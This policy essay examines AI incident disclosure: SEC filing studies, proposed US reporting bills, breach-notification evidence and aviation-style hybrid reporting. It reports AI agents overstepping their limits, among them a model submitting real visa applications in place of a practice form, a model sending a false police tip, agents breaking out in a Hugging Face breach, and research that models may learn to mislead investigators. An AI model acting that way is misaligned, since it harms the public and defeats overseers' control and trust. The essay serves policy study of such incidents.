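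The two studies count different things as disclosure. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet's annual report had already warned that its AI work might create risks "related to harmful content", so Allmendinger and colleagues count this type of risk as disclosed. Under Chincholikar and Chawla's method, the same warning would count as generic risk language because it doesn't mention the student's conversation. The table shows how strongly the result depends on this choice.

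| What counts as disclosure | Study | Incidents without it |
|---|---|---|
| The filing identifies the incident | Chincholikar and Chawla | 98.7% |
| It identifies the incident or a related legal matter | Chincholikar and Chawla | 97.7% |
| It at least discusses the same kind of technology and the same kind of harm | Chincholikar and Chawla | 70.4% |
| It at least discusses one of the two | Chincholikar and Chawla | 7.2% |
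| The company itself reports the incident | Allmendinger and colleagues | 98.3% |
| The company discloses the same type of risk, out of 24 | Allmendinger and colleagues | 50% |
| It discloses a risk in the same broad group, out of 7 | Allmendinger and colleagues | 42% |
| It discloses any kind of AI harm | Allmendinger and colleagues | 26% |

The two studies used different samples but found that companies reported the event itself at similar rates, for 1.3% of incidents in one study and 1.7% in the other. An investor who reads the filings can often learn that a company's AI might cause a certain kind of harm, but rarely that it already has.

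Matching by type of risk does show which harms companies leave out of their filings altogether. Allmendinger and colleagues found no matching warning for 33% of system failures, such as crashes and false chatbot answers, compared with 98% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. In one such case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet's filings contained no warning about that type of risk.

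The share of incidents without a matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Most companies began to warn about AI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and only 6% of the new warnings came within a year of a similar incident at the same company. A broad new warning can cover many later incidents without describing any of them, so the lower share doesn't mean that companies became more open about their own failures.

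Neither study shows that the law required a company to disclose any of these incidents. The researchers did not assess whether each one was material, and the United States imposed no general duty to report AI incidents during the period that Chincholikar and Chawla studied. They searched only three types of SEC filing, so they would count an incident as undisclosed even if the company had explained it in full on its own website.

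## Whether the gaps justify a legal duty to report

An incomplete public record doesn't by itself justify a law. The case for a legal duty to report AI incidents depends on four premises:

1. AI companies hold safety information that the public record lacks.
2. They will not reliably share it unless a law requires them to.
3. A legal duty would bring the information out.
4. The gain would exceed the cost.

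### What companies know

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a government website and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications. A clerk would have little reason to suspect that an incomplete form came from an AI, so the AIID's editors could hardly have recorded the event before Anthropic disclosed it. Cases like this, together with the tens of thousands of episodes that Axios reported, leave little doubt that companies hold information the public record lacks.

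Companies don't always know about incidents involving their own models either. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the two months before Anthropic detected the tip. For this reason, GovAI wants laws to specify which data developers must preserve and to require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to their source.

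### Why companies don't reliably share it

McGregor always hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own incident data. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains why companies mostly haven't. Anyone who sues for damages must establish a harm, and a company's written account of how its product hurt someone helps them do that. A court can order the company to hand the account over. The account is more useful to the plaintiff when engineers describe the cause honestly.

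This risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies still collect user complaints, bug reports and model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the words "harm" or "incident".

McGregor advises companies to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That could make one company's products safer, but its competitors would learn nothing from it, which is the problem McGregor founded the AIID to solve.

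Some companies do share what they know. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days of OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. Leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how the companies use it.

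Companies therefore do disclose incidents voluntarily, but irregularly. OpenAI came forward only after the victim had announced the breach. In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) said that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

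McGregor's explanation is based on long experience, not measurement. Companies probably also avoid reporting to prevent embarrassment and protect trade secrets, and legal protection for those who report would not remove either motive.

McGregor thinks governments should begin with security incidents. They have collected reports of computer vulnerabilities for decades, and most people accept that this serves both companies and the public. Collecting evidence of harm is politically harder because it can increase the liabilities of powerful companies. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's power to gather and publish data on dangerous products is still contested.

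Requiring reports of security incidents first would cover breaches like the one at Hugging Face, but it would leave out chatbots that encourage self-harm, false entries in medical notes and wrongful arrests, which make up much of what the AIID was built to record. McGregor therefore proposes it as a first step, and wants governments to label the data as security incidents so that nobody mistakes it for a record of all AI harm.

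### What breach notification laws achieved

American states adopted data breach laws at different times, so researchers could compare them. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity theft reports that consumers made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. It compared the change in the number of reports after a state adopted a law with the change in states that had not yet done so, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%.

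That effect is modest, though the true one could be larger. A notice prompts people to check their accounts, so a new law may lead more victims to complain even as thefts fall.

A company can also break a notification law by not reporting a breach. Unreported breaches cannot be counted directly, so *Estimating the Size of the Iceberg from Its Tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) used differences between state laws to investigate them. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020), which studied breaches and identity theft from 2005 to 2017, found that the laws reduced identity theft only slightly, but that security specialists learned of more breaches when attorneys general published the notices they received.

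These results support a duty to report, but the 6.1% figure doesn't apply to AI. Breach laws work partly because customers who are notified can freeze their credit, and partly because companies improve their security to avoid the expense and embarrassment of notifying them. Reports under the California and New York AI laws are confidential, so the people affected may never hear of an incident and the company may not be embarrassed. Most of the benefit therefore depends on what officials do with the reports.

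A data breach is also easier to define than an AI incident. An outsider either obtained the Social Security numbers or did not, and the business can usually count the people affected. An AI incident may have no identifiable victim, and engineers may disagree about whether anything went wrong. October 2026 guidance from three US agencies defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The word "significant" leaves the company much more room for judgement than a list of stolen records does.

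Even an honest investigation may reach the wrong answer. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding success, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. They add that scientists have no reliable method for minimising this and that there are no standards yet for analysing AI incidents.

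The first duties specific to AI have had mixed results. OpenAI notified the European authorities about Hugging Face, but California's view is that the company had no duty to notify the state. A duty to report can reveal information, but only about events that the law defines as reportable and that the company has detected.

### Objections and replies

A duty to report could worsen the problem McGregor describes if companies, fearing liability, respond by investigating less or writing less down. The usual reply is a safe harbour. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. GovAI recommends pilot schemes to encourage early and candid reports. Keeping reports confidential serves the same purpose.

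A safe harbour that is too broad would leave the people harmed to bear their own losses. A narrower rule could make the report inadmissible in court but still let victims sue using other evidence, such as the agent's original logs. The White House task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Limiting regulatory liability would not address McGregor's main concern, private lawsuits.

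A law that requires reports only after death or catastrophe sets its threshold too high and will miss most of the warnings. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the more serious cases, and follow-up to ensure that developers fix what failed and others learn from it.

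OpenAI accepts part of this argument. In August 2026, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, and became the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defines serious incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information.

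The Hugging Face breach would probably meet that definition, but the visa applications and the false police tip probably would not, because submitting a form or a tip doesn't necessarily bypass a security control or expose a secret. OpenAI's amendment would fix the gap that its own incident revealed, while GovAI's would also cover kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet.

Lower reporting thresholds mean more reports, but the agency's workload and costs depend more on how many it investigates. Suppose it receives 20,000 reports a year and each employee works 1,800 hours. If every report takes an hour to read and sort, the agency needs about 11 people. If every report needs a 40-hour investigation, it needs about 444. The agency could take short, standardised reports of near misses, look for patterns in them, and reserve full investigations for serious incidents.

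Companies would have costs too, because they would have to monitor their models, preserve logs and pay people to investigate incidents. The federal guidance already recommends much of this, including tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis, so a careful developer would need to add little more than the report. A careless developer would pay more, but its failures are the ones the public most needs to know about. Nobody has yet measured the total cost or the harm that reporting would prevent, so the claim that the benefit would justify the cost remains a judgement. That claim is easiest to defend for a duty that covers a few large developers and requires little detail about minor events.

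Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where its developer can't see what it does. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. A developer with a legal duty to report such an attack could do so only if someone else told it about the attack.

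Matias and Zhang therefore propose reporting across the whole supply chain, including the companies that build agents from a model and those that deploy them. They also argue that a threshold based on computing power can't account for agents, and that the law should consider how independently a system acts, which tools it can use and where it operates. Easier reporting would help small organisations that have no compliance department. These changes wouldn't make criminals report their own worms, but a hospital or business attacked by one could report it.

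### Two bills in Congress

Two US bills from June 2026 differ on whether reporting should be mandatory. Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced H.R. 9333, which would create a voluntary programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A week later, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9477, which would require developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce.

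| | H.R. 9333 | H.R. 9477 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
| Duty to report | None | Within 7 days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event has occurred |
| Who reports | Anyone who chooses to | Developers of models that the Secretary designates as posing significant risks |
| Subject | Flaws in AI systems, whether or not they caused harm | Dangerous behaviour or capabilities, theft of model weights, and some near misses |
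| Public access | A national database, with rules on disclosure still to come | Reports exempt from public records laws |
| Maximum penalty | None | $2 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately |
| Status | Approved in committee, but not passed by the House | In committee since 25 June 2026 |

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST build a database of flaws, meaning conditions that allow a system to violate a safety or security policy. For incidents, NIST would only bring interested groups together to consider a voluntary process and assess whether it would be useful and worth the money. NIST would report to Congress within three years. McGregor welcomed the bill's work on definitions and its voluntary starting point.

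The U.S. House of Representatives' mandatory reporting bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), addresses several of the objections. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and governments could not use the information to regulate the company, except to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty. Victims could still sue with evidence they obtained independently, but that may do little to help people who don't know that an AI system harmed them, since the reports they could learn it from would be secret.

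The bill's near-miss clause resembles the AIID's definition of near harm. A developer would have to report a serious event that was reasonably likely to happen and that only luck, or someone else's action, prevented. The clause would not apply if the developer's own safeguards stopped the event. But the bill separately covers a model's attempts, successful or not, to deceive its operators, bypass safeguards or gain unauthorised access. It exempts behaviour that appears only because a test was designed to produce it, unless that behaviour suggests the model would act similarly in ordinary use. The Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable, because the agents went well beyond the test they had been given.

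The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9333 unanimously, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The same committee approved a similar voluntary bill in September 2024 (Axios, *House Science advances two AI bills*, 2024), but it never became law. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no action on H.R. 9477 since its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. H.R. 9333 and H.R. 9477 will both lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

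Federal law could also weaken the duties that states have created. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would replace state rules on incident reporting, including those in California, New York and Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that if a court struck down the bill's federal duties, its ban on state rules could survive, leaving neither the federal duties nor the state rules in force. White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* reports that some members at a House hearing on 2 December 2026 indicated that existing law might be enough to deal with AI-driven cyber threats.

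### Combining voluntary and mandatory reports

Aviation uses both approaches. US aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and certain serious incidents. The NTSB investigates, and the law bars lawyers from using its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

Alongside this duty, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so the reports don't go to the agency that punishes violations. NASA removes identifying details before adding reports to a public database. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

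Mandatory reporting in aviation covers a small number of serious events that operators can't easily hide. The voluntary system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, many about errors that nobody else would have noticed. Those reports can show that pilots keep misreading the same instruction, but not how often, because many pilots never report it.

AI companies could report serious incidents to a regulator while their engineers reported near misses to a separate body with no power to punish. Confidentiality would be harder to maintain than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might make the same mistake at the same airport, but only a handful of engineers may have seen an unreleased model escape from a particular test, so removing the name from a report might not hide who wrote it.

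*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for CSET, proposes a similar combination, a hybrid system of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports based on reporting systems in other fields. Citizen reports matter because a company may not know about a harm, or may not regard it as one. Someone misidentified by a facial recognition system has a reason to report it even if the developer and the police don't. Citizen reports only help if someone reads them, and California's law doesn't require anyone to.

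### What public databases would still add

Like SB 53, the federal duty proposed in H.R. 9477 would not cover most of what the AIID records, including the errors in the bankruptcy motion and the misuse of licence-plate readers. Public databases can record such events because they set no minimum level of damage and do not restrict which companies are covered.

Voluntary records are also open to everyone. A hospital choosing an AI scribe can read the Australian patient's case in the AIID, but it couldn't read a confidential notification about the same product. This difference could become more important as more reporting duties take effect, because a company that has privately told a regulator about a failure may feel less pressure to tell the public.

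Public records can also help an authority find companies that failed to notify it. Suppose its staff review a year of AIID records and find 20 events that seem to meet the legal threshold. If companies reported 14 of them, the authority can ask about the other six. Investigators may find that some fall below the threshold and others are violations.

The authority could also check how many of the notifications it received had appeared in the AIID. This would give the first direct measure of how many such events the public record misses. However, companies may be more likely to notify an authority after a newspaper has reported the event, which would make the AIID look more complete than it is. Outsiders can't make this comparison while individual notifications remain secret, but an authority could publish the totals in its annual report without naming any company.
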